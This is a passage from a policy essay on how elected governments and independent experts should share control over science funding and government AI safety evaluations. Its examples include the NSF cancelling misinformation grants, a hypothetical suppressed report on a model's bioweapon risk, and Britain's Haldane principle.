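| Public preferences are settled | Weak: NSF reversed its policy in 2025 | Fairly strong: politicians in both US parties have asked for publication |
| Governments have trouble keeping the promise | Moderate: projects outlast governments | Strong: a bad result gives the government a reason to hide it |
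| The methods work and outside experts can judge them | Moderate: methods vary widely | Moderate: many tests are new, but outsiders can criticize published ones |
| No big choices about values or who gains | Weak: the choice of subject is itself in dispute | Moderate: a bad result can cost a company business |

The last condition is too strict if read literally. *Independent Agencies, Distribution, and Legitimacy* points out that interest rate decisions also make some people richer and others poorer, so an absolute ban on decisions with that effect would end central bank independence. An evaluation should not fail the test just because it causes a company to lose some customers.

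### A new government ends misinformation grants

Elected politicians have a good claim to the power to stop funding misinformation research. Whether the government should pay for it depends partly on how people weigh false information against the risk of official pressure on speech, and a scientist's vote on that should count no more than anyone else's. *Unheard Nerds* quotes a later and shorter version of Blinder's test, under which a decision is poorly suited to technocrats "if value judgments are central" to it. The best counterargument is that governments need the findings whatever their politics. NIST's consortium kept studying misinformation for the intelligence agencies after NSF had cancelled university grants on the subject. That makes the policy look inconsistent, but elected governments have the right to set inconsistent policies.

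The claim is much weaker for grants that NSF had already awarded. The unspent money on the terminated misinformation grants that Indicator confirmed was roughly 0.1 percent of the annual budget of NSF's main research account. NSF could have let those grants finish and still stopped awarding new ones on misinformation.

If a rule protected existing grants, an outgoing government could abuse it by approving many long ones just before an election. Limiting the length of grants would contain the problem. Suppose that NSF starts the same number of four-year grants on a subject every year, and a new president allows no new ones. Spending on the subject falls to 75 percent of its old level in the first year, 50 percent in the second, 25 percent in the third and zero in the fourth. The remaining payments on the old grants would total one and a half times a normal year's spending, and the new policy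 would take full effect within one presidential term.

A president who believes the research is doing harm will not want to wait three years, but the government should then have to show what harm a particular project is doing. NSF did not do this in 2025.

### A government suppresses an unwelcome evaluation

Suppose a government testing body finds that a new model gives dangerous help with biological weapons, and that the model's developer is close to the president. Officials order the testers to keep the result secret. They could defend the order by saying that publishing the result would help terrorists, that the test might be wrong, or that an elected government is accountable for the consequences.

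The security argument can justify withholding details. A report can leave out the testers' questions and the model's answers and still tell the public that the model failed. Testers can also give the developer a few weeks to fix the problem. If the test might be wrong, the usual remedy is to let other experts examine it.

The appeal to democracy counts against officials who hide safety findings, because neither voters nor members of Congress can judge how a government handles a dangerous model if it conceals the danger from them. Pamuk (2019), in *Justifying Public Funding for Science*, argues that the usual defenses of public science neglect its role as the modern state's source of knowledge. Pamuk, in *How to Save Science*, adds that citizens need science to hold policymakers accountable. Unlike canceling a line of research, which gives up knowledge the government might have had, burying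 an evaluation withholds existing knowledge from the people who paid for it.

Publishing results is also the kind of promise Tucker thinks politicians need help keeping. Before anyone knows the result, a government benefits from promising to publish, because the public will then believe a report that finds no problems. If the result is bad, the government would prefer to break the promise. A blanket order, such as the 2026 pause on the US center's public reports, can also keep bad results from the public, even if no one in government has read them.

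Truman's objection to the 1947 bill mostly does not apply to testers who only report what they find. They advise, as he thought scientists should, and officials decide whether to restrict the model. His warning about conflicts of interest does apply, so testers should at least disclose their financial ties to the companies whose models they test. Elected politicians should also decide which risks the testers look for, because how much danger to accept is a question of values. But a right to publish does little good if officials can exempt a favored company's model from testing, so the law would have to require tests of every model above some threshold.

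### Dividing the decisions

Both examples suggest a compromise in which politicians decide how much to spend and for what purposes, while others choose the projects and publish the results. This resembles what *The Democratization of Science* calls the standard account, in which the public sets the ends and scientists deal with facts and means. Kitcher's position is similar. According to Longino (2022) in *Science and the Common Good*, he would let the public control the research agenda and the uses of science but not its methods.

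Britain has written part of this compromise into law as the Haldane principle. The *Higher Education and Research Act 2017* defines it as the principle that decisions on individual research proposals are "best taken following an evaluation" of their quality and likely impact, for example by peer review. The protection is weak because ministers only have to "have regard" to the principle when they fund or direct UKRI's research councils, so they can consider it and still decide otherwise. The principle does not mention publication, and it does not cover AISI or ARIA.

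The hardest part of the compromise is separating a purpose from a project. Tucker doubts that politics and administration can be cleanly separated, and in a small field it is almost impossible. If only three university groups in a country study whether models deceive their testers, a minister who removes deception from the list of priorities has in effect cancelled three projects. The US government went further in *Thakur v. Trump* when it described each grant as a separate program. Requiring politicians to publish their priorities before researchers apply, in terms broad enough to cover competing proposals, would partly address the problem. A government could still exclude a whole subject, but it could not easily single out one laboratory.

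The compromise also lets politicians punish a testing body by cutting its budget after an unwelcome report, which is a risk with any annual budget. But a budget cut is at least public, so the opposition can ask why it came so soon after the report, whereas an instruction to delay publication may never become known.

Elected governments will sometimes need to overrule the experts, particularly on security. Tucker's rules for independent agencies allow this if the law spells out the power and the government discloses its use to the legislature and the public. Such a rule would let a minister withhold an AISI evaluation that could help an attacker, but the minister would have to tell Parliament that the evaluation existed.
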